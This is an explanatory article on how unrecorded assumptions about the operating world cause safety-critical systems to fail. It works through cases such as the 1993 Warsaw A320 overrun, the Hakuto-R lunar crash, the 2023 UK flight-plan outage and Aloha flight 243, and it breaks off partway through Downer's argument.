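# Unmodelled operating conditions and hidden assumptions in safety-critical systems

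## What a safety claim assumes about the world

A safety-critical system is one whose failure can kill or injure people, such as the brakes of an airliner, a radiotherapy machine or the software that steers a driverless car. Before such a system goes into service, its makers have to give reasons for believing that it is safe. Those reasons always concern the place where it will run, the people who will use it and the equipment it will connect to, as well as the system itself. For example, an engineer who shows that a car can stop within 40 metres has made assumptions about the tyres and the road.

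Engineers write down and test some of these assumptions but leave others unrecorded, often because they seemed too obvious to mention. Aviation, spaceflight, missile defence and driverless cars have all had failures in which the equipment worked and the program did what its designers had specified, but the design was wrong for the circumstances.

An *operating condition* is any state of the surroundings, the users, the connected systems or the system's own history that can affect how the system behaves in use. Examples are standing water on a runway and a pilot's habit of landing fast. An *unmodelled condition* is an operating condition that the requirements, analyses, tests or training data behind a safety claim omit or misrepresent. A *hidden assumption* is a statement about the world that must be true for a safety claim to hold, but that nobody recorded or tested as an assumption. Unmodelled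 conditions and hidden assumptions often occur together. For example, designers who never thought about standing water have probably also assumed, without writing it down, that an aircraft's wheels turn as it moves along the runway.

### Requirement, specification and world

In the 1990s, the software researchers Michael Jackson and Pamela Zave worked out how such assumptions enter a claim. *The meaning of requirements* (Jackson, 1997) separates the machine, which is the programmed computer to be built, from the environment, which is the part of the world where people will feel and judge the machine's effects. A requirement, R, is about the environment. Someone who orders a lift controller wants the car to come when a passenger presses the button, not a change in the controller's memory. But the controller can only switch a motor and read some floor sensors. A specification, S, describes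 what the machine must do at its boundary with the environment, using only the signals that cross that boundary.

Something has to carry the effect from the motor switch to the car, and that is a set of facts about motors, cables and shafts that hold whatever the program does. Statements of those facts make up W, for world (Jackson's 1997 paper has the letter E). The whole claim then reads:

W, S ⊢ R

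Jackson requires that R be deducible from W and S with no further knowledge of the environment, so any fact the deduction needs has to appear in W.

Jackson's lift shows how much can depend on one such fact. The sensor at each floor is on while the car is anywhere from 8.25 inches below the floor to a quarter of an inch above it, and a rising car coasts another 8 inches after the motor stops. The program therefore cuts the motor when the sensor comes on, and the car stops a quarter of an inch below the floor. The 8-inch figure appears nowhere in the program. If a differently loaded car coasts 10 inches, the program will still cut the motor at the same point, and the car will stop an inch and three quarters above the floor, leaving a step for the passengers.

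Jackson and Zave (1995), in *Deriving Specifications from Requirements*, apply the same reasoning to a zoo turnstile, where the requirement is that entries never exceed payments. The machine cannot observe entries. It receives a signal when someone inserts a coin or pushes the barrier, and it can lock and unlock the barrier. Locking enforces the requirement only because nobody enters without pushing the barrier and nobody can push it while it is locked. If a child climbs over, the requirement is violated even though the machine still meets its specification. Jackson and Zave borrow a distinction from grammar to describe the difference. R and S are in the optative mood, which expresses wishes, and developers can make them true by building something. W is in the indicative mood because it states what is the case, and correct programming cannot make it true.

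W is also much harder to get right than S. Manufacturers build computers to behave, for practical purposes, as the manual describes, but nobody has made runways or passengers conform to a description in this way. Jackson warns that any general statement about the environment may have an unlimited number of exceptions, and that the claim that a system meets its requirements can be no more accurate than the description of the world it relies on. That description must also be true of the world once the machine is running, and new machines change traffic patterns and human habits in ways that are hard to predict.

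### The landing at Warsaw

On 14 September 1993 a Lufthansa Airbus A320 with 70 people on board landed at Warsaw in heavy rain, ran off the end of the runway and hit an embankment. The captain in command and one passenger died. Teachers of requirements engineering have used the case ever since. The Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw's *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (1994) records the rules that governed the aircraft's braking.

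An airliner has three means of stopping. Spoilers are panels that rise from the wings and destroy their lift, which puts the aircraft's weight on its wheels. Thrust reversers turn the engine exhaust forwards. Then there are the wheel brakes. Ground spoilers or reversers that deploy in flight can bring an aircraft down, so the A320's designers tied them to signals from the landing gear. In Jackson and Zave's terms, with R and W reconstructed from the evident purpose of the rules, the design comes to this:

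- **R:** When the crew selects spoilers and reverse thrust, both come on promptly if the aircraft is on the runway, and neither comes on if it is in the air.
- **S:** Extend the spoilers if both main landing-gear struts are under compression, which takes a load of at least 6,300 kg on each, or if the wheels on both main legs are turning at more than 72 knots. Deploy the reversers only if both struts are under compression.
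- **W:** An aircraft in the air never produces these signals. An aircraft that has landed produces them almost at once, because its weight settles on both legs and the runway spins its wheels.

The wheel brakes followed a separate rule and became available when the wheels on both main legs reached 80 percent of a reference speed calculated by the brake computer. Elsewhere in its report, the Commission also gives a figure of 72 knots.

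Earlier arrivals had reported windshear, a sudden change of wind that can reduce an aircraft's lift close to the ground, and the crew added speed as a precaution, as Lufthansa's procedures recommended. The wind reported by the tower should have been partly a headwind, but a weather front was crossing the airport, and at touchdown the aircraft had a tailwind of 18 knots, against a permitted maximum of 10. It had crossed the 50-foot mark at 159 knots, about 29 knots above the landing speed for its weight. The pilot held the right wing low to counter the crosswind, so the right main leg touched first, 770 metres along the 2,800-metre runway, and its strut switch closed. The left strut compressed nine seconds later, when the aircraft was at 1,525 metres. The spoilers and reversers started to deploy only then, and the wheel brakes took about four seconds more. The aircraft left the runway at 72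 knots.

The half of W about flight was true, but the half about landing was false. *Engineering Analysis of the Landing Sequence* (Leyman, 1996) estimates that at 152 knots the wings were still lifting 51.5 tonnes of an aircraft that weighed about 59, which left a little over 7 tonnes on the wheels. The spoilers needed 6.3 tonnes on each of two struts, or 12.6 in total, so even a landing with the wings level would have meant a wait of about four seconds. Wheel speed could also trigger the spoilers, but three of the four main tyres were badly worn and the runway was flooded. With so little weight pressing them down, the tyres aquaplaned, sliding on a film of water, and did not spin up. Too much speed was therefore enough to weaken both the main signal and its apparent backup.

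Many retellings are simpler than this. *Software Requirements Specification & Analysis*, a set of teaching slides by Atlee, Berry and colleagues (2020), gives a specification that enables reverse thrust if and only if the wheel sensor detects pulses. The assumption that fails is that a moving aircraft has turning wheels. This version illustrates the logic well but is historically inaccurate, because the rule for the reversers did not involve wheel speed, and they could not deploy until the left strut compressed. Anyone who learns only this version will blame the water and miss the roles of the aircraft's speed and bank.

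The Main Commission put the crew's decisions first, noting that the crew could still have abandoned the landing. It treated the braking rules, which relied on the false assumption, as a design feature that made matters worse. The crew could not override those rules. Leyman estimated how the stopping distance would have changed if one thing had been different at a time. As flown, the aircraft needed 3,160 metres to stop. Under a rule that accepted one main leg plus the nose wheel, which Airbus used on the A330 and A340, it would have needed about 2,745 metres, just inside the runway. With no aquaplaning the figure was around 2,350 metres, and with airspeed and tailwind at the limits in Lufthansa's manual it was 2,225. Leyman declined to pick a single cause. He had to guess some of the aerodynamic values, so the 55-metre margin for the changed rule is too small to rely on.

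He calculated that the braking logic would work at up to 23 knots above the normal approach speed. Airbus's manual allowed pilots to add 15 knots for windshear, and Lufthansa's allowed 20, which left 3 knots to spare in gusty weather. This bears directly on W, because whether an aircraft would reliably signal its landing depended partly on how an airline had written its procedures.

Engineers can repair a claim like this by changing S so that the claim needs weaker assumptions about the world, as in the rule with the nose wheel, or by changing the circumstances so that W is true again. Leyman had heard informally that Lufthansa took the second approach by advising its pilots to use less flap in extreme weather, and that Airbus did so by adding logic that reduces lift at touchdown.

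### Broken parts, wrong programs and false assumptions

A jammed switch on the left strut could have caused the same nine-second delay, but that would be a broken component, which a mechanic could find and replace. If the strut switches were sound and the wheels were spinning at 80 knots, a programmer who had typed 92 instead of 72 could also have caused it, but a test against the specification would expose that error. At Warsaw, the Main Commission found the aircraft serviceable and its documents in order, and the spoilers and reversers deployed when the rules required. The program would have passed a test against S both before and after the accident. Finding the fault required comparing W with how aircraft actually land.

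Hall and Silva (2006), in *A conceptual model for the analysis of mishaps in human-operated safety-critical systems*, express this in the notation. Designers who misunderstand the world prove W′, S ⊢ R, where W′ is the world they have in mind. The proof may be flawless, but it describes a world in which the system will never be installed. Their example of a W′ is a description of landings that leaves out aquaplaning. They distinguish this from a misunderstood requirement, which they illustrate with a targeting device that reset its target coordinates to its own position after a battery change. In December 2001, several soldiers died when the bomb they had called for fell on them. On Hall and Silva's reading, the requirements failed to rule out a target at the device's own position.

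A broken sensor also makes some statement in W false if W includes statements about the equipment, so the categories tend to blur. *Performing a More Realistic and Complete Safety Analysis* (Ulfat-Bunyadi, Hatebur and Heisel, 2017) deals with this by splitting W in two. An *expectation* is a duty that a person or device has to perform, for example that the strut switch must close when the strut compresses. A *domain hypothesis* is a description of the world that has to be true, such as that the struts compress when the aircraft has landed. A jammed switch violates the expectation, whereas at Warsaw every switch worked and the hypothesis was false. Fault-tree analysis, in which engineers trace a possible accident back through the failures that could produce it, usually stops at the sensors, so it covers the jammed switch but not the false hypothesis. The paper proposes extending the tree one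 step further, but adds that developers are often unaware of the assumptions they make, which limits what any diagram can include.

In *Airbus A320 Braking as Predicate-Action Diagrams*, Ladkin suggests giving the real quantity and the measured one separate names. A designer who has to write both "touchdown", the event on the runway, and "sensed touchdown", the value in the computer, is more likely to ask when they might differ.

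Real accidents mix the categories. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a broken valve had stuck open while the control panel indicated that it was shut. The indicator was working, but as Jackson explains, it showed whether current was flowing in the electromagnet that worked the valve. Operators had to infer the valve's position from that, and the inference was sound only until the valve stuck.

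### Stated limits and unstated ones

Many industries use a *safety case*, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. Hall and Silva treat the safety case as the "proof" in W, S ⊢ R, taking proof loosely to mean any argument that the three fit together. A safety case that describes the wrong environment can therefore be wrong even if its reasoning is correct.

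Makers of automated vehicles write down part of that environment as the *operational design domain*, or ODD. *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (Birkemeyer, King and Schaefer, 2023) takes its definition from ISO 21448, a road-vehicle safety standard, in which the ODD is the set of circumstances that the designers of an automated driving system meant it to handle. Road types, weather and traffic events all belong to it. The standard sorts driving scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. It mainly covers danger that arises when nothing has broken, so its users need the idea of a *triggering condition*, a condition in use that turns a limitation of an unbroken system into hazardous behaviour. The term comes from the car industry but fits Warsaw well. The aircraft had made 6,721 flights under braking rules with the same limitation, which became dangerous only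 in a fast, banked landing on a flooded runway.

Leaving a condition out of a design is often proper. The A320's operations manual set a tailwind limit of 10 knots, and its tables of landing distances stopped there. Stronger tailwinds were deliberately excluded, and any pilot could look up the limit. Pilots could also add 20 knots of speed for windshear, and a note warned that excess speed might lengthen the landing roll by about a quarter. But the Main Commission found no method in the manual for calculating the distance they would then need, although it had corrections for much smaller influences such as icing. The manual's writers may have overlooked this, or they may have thought the note sufficient. Without a recorded decision, neither an outsider nor the next engineer who relies on the tables can tell which.

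Relying on a documented limit still means assuming that somebody will notice when conditions exceed it. The wind reports from Warsaw's tower were out of date. A cockpit display showed the true wind, and the crew discussed the change but carried on. An automated car with an operational design domain faces the same difficulty, so Birkemeyer and colleagues want tests on both sides of the boundary to check that the car can recognise which side it is on.

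A system can detect a condition that its designers did not model. At Warsaw, the right strut switch closed on first contact, and the flight recorder logged the nose wheel on the ground three seconds later. For the next six seconds the aircraft ran along the runway on two of its three legs. Under the A330's rule, that would have been enough to start the braking. Under the A320's rule, it was not enough until the left strut compressed too. Another sensor would not have helped unless someone had also decided what the aircraft should do with one main leg down and the other bearing little weight. Designers of driverless cars face the same problem with flooded roads, because they have to engineer a safe response to the water as well as a way to detect it.

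## Kinds of operating conditions that models leave out

Conditions such as standing water and fast landings are easy to name after an accident, but engineers who want to find them beforehand need some idea of where to look. The table below sorts possible conditions by what differs from the model, either in the world or in how people use the system.

| Kind of condition | An assumption it can break | Example |
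|---|---|---|
| Physical surroundings | Light, weather, radiation and terrain stay within what the equipment tolerates | The flooded runway at Warsaw |
| True readings that look like sensor faults | A sudden jump in a reading means that the sensor has failed | A lunar lander crossing a crater rim |
| Valid but unusual inputs | The program can make sense of any data that obeys the rules | Two places with the same code in one flight plan |
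| Unusual objects and arrangements | Things appear in their usual places | Cars riding on a trailer |
| Temporary rules and human authority | The posted signs and signals are the rules in force | A police officer waving traffic through a red light |
| Length of use, and reuse in a new setting | The system will run no longer than it did in tests, and nowhere else | A Patriot missile battery whose timing error grew with every hour it ran; the first Ariane 5 rocket, which flew with software from Ariane 4 |
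| Behaviour of users | People respond as the designers expect | Boeing 737 MAX pilots facing a fault in flight |
| Connected systems and infrastructure | Other systems send what they have always sent | A central service that adds points to a flight plan |
| Combinations | Conditions that are harmless singly are harmless together | Speed, tailwind and water at Warsaw |

Recent failures in aviation and spaceflight illustrate the first three rows well, because the people responsible published a good deal about what went wrong.

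### Radiation and the A320's flight-control computers

On 30 October 2025 a JetBlue Airbus A320 was cruising at 35,000 feet between Mexico and Florida, in smooth air and clear weather, when its nose dropped. The aircraft lost about 100 feet, according to an account by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which is investigating; the independent website NTSB Reports (2025) reproduces the account. Eighteen passengers and four flight attendants suffered minor injuries, and the crew diverted to Tampa. A notice from the French accident investigators, BEA's *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue*, adds that the autopilot corrected the movement after four or five seconds, and that the drop probably came while one elevator aileron computer (ELAC) was taking over from another. ELACs move the surfaces on the tail and wings that pitch and roll the aircraft.

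Four weeks later, Airbus (2025) blamed "intense solar radiation" in a press release, saying it could corrupt data that the flight controls need. The company's alert to airlines, *Removal of ELAC B L104* (2025), traced the weakness to a computer called ELAC B running a software standard called L104. Earlier software on the same computer did not have the problem. According to the alert, the elevators could, in the worst case, move without any command and overstress the airframe. Airlines had to reinstall the previous standard, L103+, before each aircraft's next flight, which took about three hours of work. Some 6,000 aircraft were potentially affected, and by 1 December, according to an update from Airbus (2025), fewer than 100 still needed the change. The US regulator's order, the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026), estimates that about 550 of the 2,007 aircraft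 of these types on the US register might need it.

At cruising height, a high-energy particle from background radiation can flip a stored bit, which engineers call a *single event upset*. *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?* (Daniels, 2026) describes the usual defences. Error-correcting memory repairs many flipped bits, but it does not protect the small stores of data inside the processor, so designers rely mainly on redundancy. In one common arrangement, three channels do the same calculation and a voter takes the majority result, overriding a single corrupted channel. Software can add another layer of protection. On the landing-gear system of the Airbus A380, Daniels's team kept three copies of every critical value, one with all its bits inverted, so that the program could spot a corrupted copy and restore it from the others.

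The safety claim for L104 assumed, roughly, that if a particle flipped a bit in an ELAC, some check would catch the error before the elevators moved far enough to matter. Airbus has not published what L104 changed, so the origin of the mistake can only be inferred. The alert lists the software as part of a programme called Safety Beyond Standard. AeroMorning's *Why Has the ELAC L104 Alert Turned into a Global Recall?* reports, from an Airbus document, that its purpose was to reduce the risk of losing control in flight. Daniels suspects that the new functions lacked a cross-check from another channel and that the programmers did not keep triple copies of the data behind them, but calls this a guess. On a mailing list for safety engineers, Ladkin (2025), in *Technical information on Airbus A320 recall?*, wrote that the clearest way for new software to make a computer more vulnerable was to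 leave out protective code that the old version had. If either is right, L103+ had a good record for reasons that no longer applied to L104.

In principle, engineers could test for this by running the new software on the real computer, deliberately flipping bits in the data it is using, and watching what happens to the elevator command. They would have to repeat the test for every software standard and include the moments when one computer hands over to the other. The test would not have required any new discovery about radiation. Daniels lists guidance on single event upsets from both the European and US regulators, and a 2011 industry paper with more than two dozen protective techniques.

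The Sun's role is less clear. In *Expert comment*, a statement from the Surrey Space Centre, Ryden and Dyer (2025) call Airbus's word "intense" puzzling, because radiation at that altitude was normal on 30 October. The big surge came on 11 November, when levels at cruising height briefly reached almost ten times normal. If a particle did cause the JetBlue upset, the unmodelled condition was probably ordinary cruising flight, and every aircraft with L104 was exposed to it every day. Daniels draws a similar conclusion from how soon the upset followed the software's release.

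The NTSB and the European regulator, EASA, have also been more cautious than Airbus about the cause. The NTSB describes the software design as a "possible contributing factor". *Airworthiness Directive AD No.: 2026-0134* (2026), which EASA issued in July 2026 to replace its emergency order, describes the computer's malfunction in similar terms. The NTSB investigation was still open in August 2026. There is therefore stronger evidence that L104 had a weakness than that this weakness injured 22 people.

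### A crater rim that looked like a broken sensor

The Japanese company ispace tried to land its Hakuto-R craft on the Moon on 26 April 2023. The craft measured its altitude with a laser rangefinder, and its software compared each measurement with the altitude expected at that stage of the descent. The engineers had added a filter that rejected the measurement if the two differed by too much, so that a faulty sensor could not disrupt the landing.

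ispace (2023) published its findings a month later. The craft had started down from about 100 kilometres and braked as planned. On the way to the landing site it passed over a cliff some 3 kilometres high, the rim of a crater, and the ground fell away beneath it. The measured altitude rose sharply. This was correct, as the newsletter Moon Monday points out, but the gap was larger than the filter allowed, so the software attributed it to a faulty sensor and ignored the rangefinder from then on. When the software's own estimate of altitude reached zero, the craft was upright, sinking at less than 1 metre per second, and about 5 kilometres above the surface. At that speed the rest of the trip would have taken more than 80 minutes. The fuel ran out and the craft fell.

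A large gap between the measured and expected altitude means that either the measurement or the expectation is wrong. The filter allowed only for a wrong measurement. In the notation of the previous section, W contained the statement that such a gap occurs only when the sensor has failed, which is true only where the ground is flat enough.

ispace traces the error to a change of plan. In February 2021 the project completed its critical design review, the meeting at which engineers confirm that a detailed design is ready to build. The company moved the landing site afterwards. It ran many landing simulations, but they did not adequately include the terrain along the new route. A simulation with the real relief would have carried the craft over the rim and tripped the filter. A cheaper test would have needed no map at all. An engineer could have fed the software a genuine 3-kilometre jump,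 followed by steady readings at the new level, and checked whether it ever started to trust the rangefinder again.

Removing the filter would have been a poor fix, because sensors do fail. ispace's second lander probably crashed in June 2025, and Scientific American's *A Japanese Spacecraft Has Crash-Landed on the Moon—Again* reports that the company's investigations pointed to problems with the craft's speed and an altitude sensor. A more careful design would set a suspicious reading aside and check it against other evidence, such as a second instrument or the next few readings. A cliff produces a sudden jump followed by consistent readings, whereas a failing sensor may produce scattered or frozen ones. This rule also makes an assumption about how sensors fail, but engineers can write that assumption down and test it on a bench.

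The A320's braking logic at Warsaw had a similar weakness, since a rule meant to guard against false signals of a landing delayed the response to a true one. Any safeguard that can reject a signal as false carries this risk, so each one should be tested with an unexpected signal that is correct.

### One code for two places

A program called FPRSA-R prepares flight plans for air traffic controllers in the UK, handling 700 to 800 an hour at busy times. On 28 August 2023, a single plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris Orly shut the program down. The Civil Aviation Authority's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc’s Flight Planning System Failure* (2024) found that the plan fully complied with international rules.

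A flight plan lists waypoints, which are named points on the map. The airline files its plan with Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation. Eurocontrol converts the plan to a European format, adds more waypoints along the same route and sends the longer version to each country concerned. FPRSA-R then has to pick out the part of the route that lies in UK airspace. For this flight it proceeded as follows:

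1. It found the entry point, a waypoint called APSOV.
2. It looked for an exit point, accepting only waypoints that the airline itself had filed. The first candidate, SITET, was one of Eurocontrol's additions, so the program correctly passed over it. The next, ETRAT, was not in the airline's plan either.
3. The third candidate was Deauville in northern France, whose code is DVL. Deauville was also missing from the airline's plan, but that plan did contain a DVL: Devil's Lake in North Dakota, much earlier on the route. The program matched the letters and accepted the point as the exit.
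4. The flight now appeared to leave UK airspace long before it entered. The program treated this as corrupt data and disconnected itself, as its designers intended, so that no false information could reach controllers.
5. The backup took over, received the same plan, went through the same steps and disconnected itself as well.

The sequence took about 20 seconds. Staff then had to enter flight plans by hand, at about 60 an hour. The disruption affected more than 700,000 people, and the panel estimated the total cost at £75 million to £100 million. It found no reports of safety incidents that resulted directly from the failure. The shutdown protected controllers from bad data, and the restrictions on departures kept traffic at a level they could handle.

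At least two assumptions failed here. One was that a code appearing in both versions of a plan meant the same place in each, which had to be true for the program's matching rule to be sound. The panel notes that more than 3,000 waypoints worldwide share a code with another, that the industry knows this well, and that international naming standards help limit the effect on route planning. The rule may have seemed reasonable because matching points by their codes would have worked for nearly every flight, including earlier flights on the same service, which had followed slightly different tracks.

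The other assumption concerned the backup. A second copy of a program gives good protection against a broken computer but none against an input that makes the program fail, because both copies will respond to that input in the same way.

Testers would have needed some imagination to find the fault in the matching rule, because four conditions had to coincide, according to the panel. The route had to include two waypoints with the same code, one before the UK and one after it, and one of them had to be close to the UK exit. The airline's plan had to contain the earlier waypoint but not the later one, which appeared only when Eurocontrol added it. The plan also had to omit the true exit point. Putting duplicate codes into a filed plan would not have been enough to reveal the fault. But the duplicates were on record, and a computer could have built routes through each pair and run them through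 Eurocontrol's conversion. At its normal rate, FPRSA-R would process 3,000 such plans in about four hours.

The assumption about the backup was much easier to test because testers didn't need to know anything about waypoints. They could have submitted any plan bad enough to stop the main system and checked whether the backup kept running. Testing how a system responds to problems generally has this advantage. There may be thousands of ways to produce an unusable plan, but the designers need to decide only once what should happen to the other plans in the queue.

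NATS, which runs the system, responded by adding filters that stop the same combination of circumstances from reaching FPRSA-R. *CAA publication of independent report into NATS technical failure* (Haigh, 2024), a statement to Parliament by the then transport secretary, cites the panel's view that those circumstances are unlikely ever to recur. However, the filters do not by themselves change what both systems would do with a different plan that they could not process.

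### How well the nine kinds hold up

Each of the three cases fits more than one row of the table. The crater rim was a physical condition and also caused a true reading that looked false. The UK failure required an unusual input, a connected system that added waypoints, and a combination of circumstances. Because one failure can involve several of the nine kinds, they are unsuitable for statistics such as the share of failures caused by weather, and are more useful as questions to ask about a design.

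Two of the cases also followed a change the developers had made. ispace moved its landing site, and Airbus put new software on an existing computer. The crater and the cosmic radiation were there before these changes. The row about reuse in a new setting should therefore cover changes to a mission or a program, even if the equipment has not moved and looks the same to its users.

Most of the rows name something in the world, but a true reading that looks like a fault depends partly on the software that interprets it, and a combination is a relation between conditions. A stricter classification would leave both out, but then an engineer working through a list of terrain and weather would have no particular reason to ask about the altitude filter.

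The table has no separate row for deliberate interference. Jamming a satellite-navigation signal, for example, would count as a change to the physical surroundings, or perhaps to a connected system. But attackers look for the conditions that a design handles worst, so how often a condition has occurred is a poor guide to what they will do.

### Published lists

ISO 34503, an international standard published in 2023, is one of several such classifications from the motor industry. It provides a vocabulary for stating the operational design domain of an automated vehicle. It divides conditions into scenery, such as road types, junctions and roadworks; environmental conditions, such as weather, light and connectivity; and dynamic elements, which are the other traffic and the vehicle's own motion. It is better than the table above for writing requirements, because manufacturers can attach measurable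 limits, such as a rate of rainfall, to many of its entries. But because it describes the setting in which a vehicle drives, it has no natural place for the hours since a computer last restarted, or for a correct reading that the software will reject.

Zendel and colleagues (2015), in *CV-HAZOP*, generated their list by a procedure instead. Chemical engineers have long used hazard and operability studies, in which a team applies guide words such as "no", "more", "less" and "reverse" to each quantity in a process. Zendel and colleagues adapted this method to computer vision, following the light from its source, through the air and off the objects in view, to the camera and the algorithm. They produced a checklist of more than 900 hazards. A team applying "more" to a lander's rangefinder would ask what happens when the altitude is greater than expected, but would still have to recognise that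 a cliff could be the cause as well as a fault. The checklist covers problems with vision, so it offers little help with a police officer's authority to overrule a traffic light, or with flight plans.

A third group of classifications deals with *corner cases*, the rare situations that a perception system is likely to handle badly. *Systematization of Corner Cases for Visual Perception in Automated Driving* (Breitenstein et al., 2020) arranges them in levels. From lowest to highest, these are faulty pixels, changes of domain (such as a new country or season), unfamiliar objects, familiar objects in odd places or numbers, and sequences of events that are unusual only when seen over time. The levels help detector designers because an odd pixel and an odd sequence call for different methods. They too start from what a camera records, so they leave out user behaviour and length of use.

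Experts also make shorter lists for particular sensors. Adee, Gansch and Liggesmeyer (2023), in *Systematic Modeling Approach for Environmental Perception Limitations in Automated Driving*, drew on two specialists to model what limits a car's lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses. In their diagram, one node stands for whether the lidar detects an object, and six others stand for weather, road condition, illumination, reflection, and two ways an object can be partly out of view.

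In *Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving*, Adee, Gansch and colleagues (2023) point out that ISO 21448, the standard that the term "triggering condition" comes from, offers its own list only as a starting point and gives no concrete method for finding missing conditions. They propose a method that turns the specialists' diagram into a Bayesian network, a model in which the links between nodes carry probabilities, and learns those probabilities using about 20,000 data points from recorded drives. The method then calculates how surprising each result in a separate set of recordings is under the model. If the rarest 5 percent of results count as surprising, a scene with 40 objects should contain about two surprises. If it contains more, the specialists look at the scene and try to work out what the diagram lacks.

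One of the example scenes shows cars loaded on a trailer, which none of the seven nodes describes. The specialists can add a node for a suspected condition and run the test again. If fewer scenes are then surprising, that is evidence for keeping the node. This is an advance on asking experts to think harder, because they can examine particular scenes that the list fails to cover. The method still depends on a person recognising what is odd about a scene. The recordings also came mostly from European motorways, and a condition that the test car never met could not produce a surprising scene.

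### Why combinations outrun any list

Suppose a team has listed 100 conditions, each either present or absent, and has checked that the system copes with each one alone. The number of ways to choose k conditions out of n is n! / (k!(n − k)!), so 100 conditions give 4,950 pairs, 161,700 sets of three and about 3.9 million sets of four. Four conditions had to coincide in the UK failure. A simulator that ran one test per second would need 45 days to test every set of four. Testing all 2¹⁰⁰ possible combinations, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰, would take about 4 × 10²² years at the same rate.

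A single run can include many conditions and so test many sets at once, which makes the task easier than those figures suggest. Each set of four conditions has 16 possible patterns of presence and absence, so there are about 63 million patterns to cover. If the simulator includes each condition independently with probability 1/2, a given pattern has a 1 in 16 chance of appearing in each run. After N runs, the expected number of missing patterns is 63 million × (15/16)^N, which drops below one at N = 279. Some set of 279 runs must therefore cover every pattern of four.

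That number is very small, and testers make use of the principle. However, it applies only to conditions that somebody has listed, and it treats each one as either present or absent. Real conditions vary by degree, and if each had ten levels, the 63 million patterns would become 39 billion. Order and position matter too. The trouble in the UK came from one DVL before the country and another after it, which a test that recorded only whether a duplicate code was present would not have captured. Many random combinations are also impossible, such as heavy snow on a hot day. When a run with 50 abnormal conditions fails, it may be hard to tell which of them mattered.

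Rare combinations of conditions can occur sooner than expected in a system that processes many inputs. If each of the four conditions in the UK case held for one flight plan in 50, independently of the others, all four would coincide on average once in 50⁴, or 6.25 million, plans. A program processing 800 plans an hour would handle that many in about 11 months.

Multiplying the separate probabilities of several conditions can greatly understate the chance that they occur together, because conditions often share a cause. In the Warsaw landing, the same weather flooded the runway, shifted the wind to a strong tailwind, and produced the windshear reports that led the crew to fly the approach faster. An analyst who multiplied the separate chances of these three conditions would have got a very small number, because that calculation treats them as independent.

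## Known, unknown and unknowable conditions

Many of the conditions that caught engineers out in the cases so far were no secret. The aviation industry knew that thousands of waypoints share a code, and regulators had published guidance on radiation upsets long before Airbus released L104. To understand why a model left something out, it helps to ask who knew about it at the time. There are four possibilities:

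- **Dismissed:** the designers knew of the condition and left it out because they judged it too unlikely.
- **Known elsewhere:** the designers did not know of it, but somebody outside the team did, such as an airline, a supplier or a researcher in another field.
- **Unconnected:** the designers knew of it but did not see that it mattered to safety.
- **Undiscovered:** nobody knew of it.

Each kind of condition needs a different remedy. Designers need to recheck their estimate for a dismissed condition, and to talk to the people who know about a condition known elsewhere. Unconnected conditions are harder to find because the designers have no reason to think that anything is missing. Only new evidence will reveal undiscovered conditions, and it may have to come from the system in use.

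### The car standard and the black swan

ISO 21448 sorts driving scenarios into four areas by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. Developers try to shrink the two hazardous areas. If they discover that a low sun blinds a car's camera, an unknown hazard becomes a known one. If they then add a radar that works despite the glare, the scenario becomes known and not hazardous.

"Unknown" in this scheme covers both conditions that people outside the team already know about and conditions that nobody has discovered. A manufacturer that treats the two alike may drive long test distances to find something that a road-maintenance crew could have quickly explained. Unconnected conditions fit the scheme badly because the team is likely to classify them as known and not hazardous, after which nobody will review them.

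The risk researcher Terje Aven (2015) comes closer to the four classes above in *Implications of black swans to the foundations and practice of risk assessment*. He defines a black swan as an extreme event that is surprising relative to someone's knowledge or beliefs. He distinguishes unknown unknowns, "unknown knowns" (which others know about but we do not) and events whose probability people judge negligible. These match the undiscovered, known-elsewhere and dismissed conditions. He has no separate type for a fact that the team knew but did not connect with a hazard, although engineers need one to describe ispace's crater or the UK's duplicate waypoints.

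Aven's definition also implies that the same event can be a black swan for an airline but no surprise to the manufacturer. Which of the four classes a condition belongs to therefore depends on who is assessing it and when.

### Aloha Airlines flight 243

The sociologist John Downer argues that some accidents are unavoidable because undiscovered conditions will always exist. *Anatomy of a Disaster* (Downer, 2010) illustrates the argument with an accident in Hawaii.

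On 28 April 1988, an Aloha Airlines Boeing 737 flying from Hilo to Honolulu with 95 people on board had just reached 24,000 feet when about 18 feet of the upper fuselage tore away. The rush of air swept a flight attendant, Clarabelle Lansing, out of the cabin to her death, and eight other people suffered serious injuries. The pilots managed to land on Maui.

Boeing had relied on two defences against cracks in the aircraft's skin. Cracks were supposed to grow slowly enough for mechanics to find them at routine inspections. If mechanics missed one, it would be turned aside by tear straps, metal bands that divided the skin into 10-inch squares. The skin would then flap open at one square and let the air out without weakening the rest of the fuselage. The design allowed for cracks of up to 40 inches.

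The company had tested both defences. Engineers drove two 15-inch blades into a pressurised section of fuselage to imitate debris from a broken engine, and the skin flapped open as planned. They also pressurised and depressurised another section 150,000 times, twice the design-life goal, and found no major cracks. The Aloha aircraft failed after 89,680 flights, about 60 percent of the tested number.

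The explanation lies in the lap joints, where one skin panel overlapped the next and glue carried the load between them. The FAA's *Boeing 737-200*, an account of the accident's lessons, reports that the gluing process was difficult to control and that parts of some joints on early 737s never bonded. The aircraft dated from 1969 and made short flights through salty air. Moisture got into the joints, corroded the metal and forced the sheets apart, so the load passed to the rivets. Tiny cracks then formed at many rivet holes along a row, which engineers call multiple site damage. These cracks could suddenly join into one too long for the tear straps to stop. Boeing had tested a new, properly bonded fuselage in a dry laboratory.

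### Downer's argument, step by step

Downer's reasoning has four steps.

1. A test cannot reproduce the whole world, so engineers have to choose which features to include, and they choose in the light of a theory. The theory of metal fatigue identified pressurisation cycles as the main cause of cracking in a fuselage. Boeing therefore reproduced the cycles and left out the salt, the years and the bad glue. A fully representative test would have needed hundreds of aircraft and taken decades.
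2. The theory rests on earlier tests with the same limitation. Downer draws here on philosophers and historians of science, including David Bloor and Thomas Kuhn, who argued that logic and experiment never settle a fact completely. To the people who hold it, a false belief can look exactly like a true one.
3. Engineers can therefore believe something false without having broken any rule of good practice.
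4. Some of these false beliefs will concern parts that keep people alive, and only a failure will expose them.

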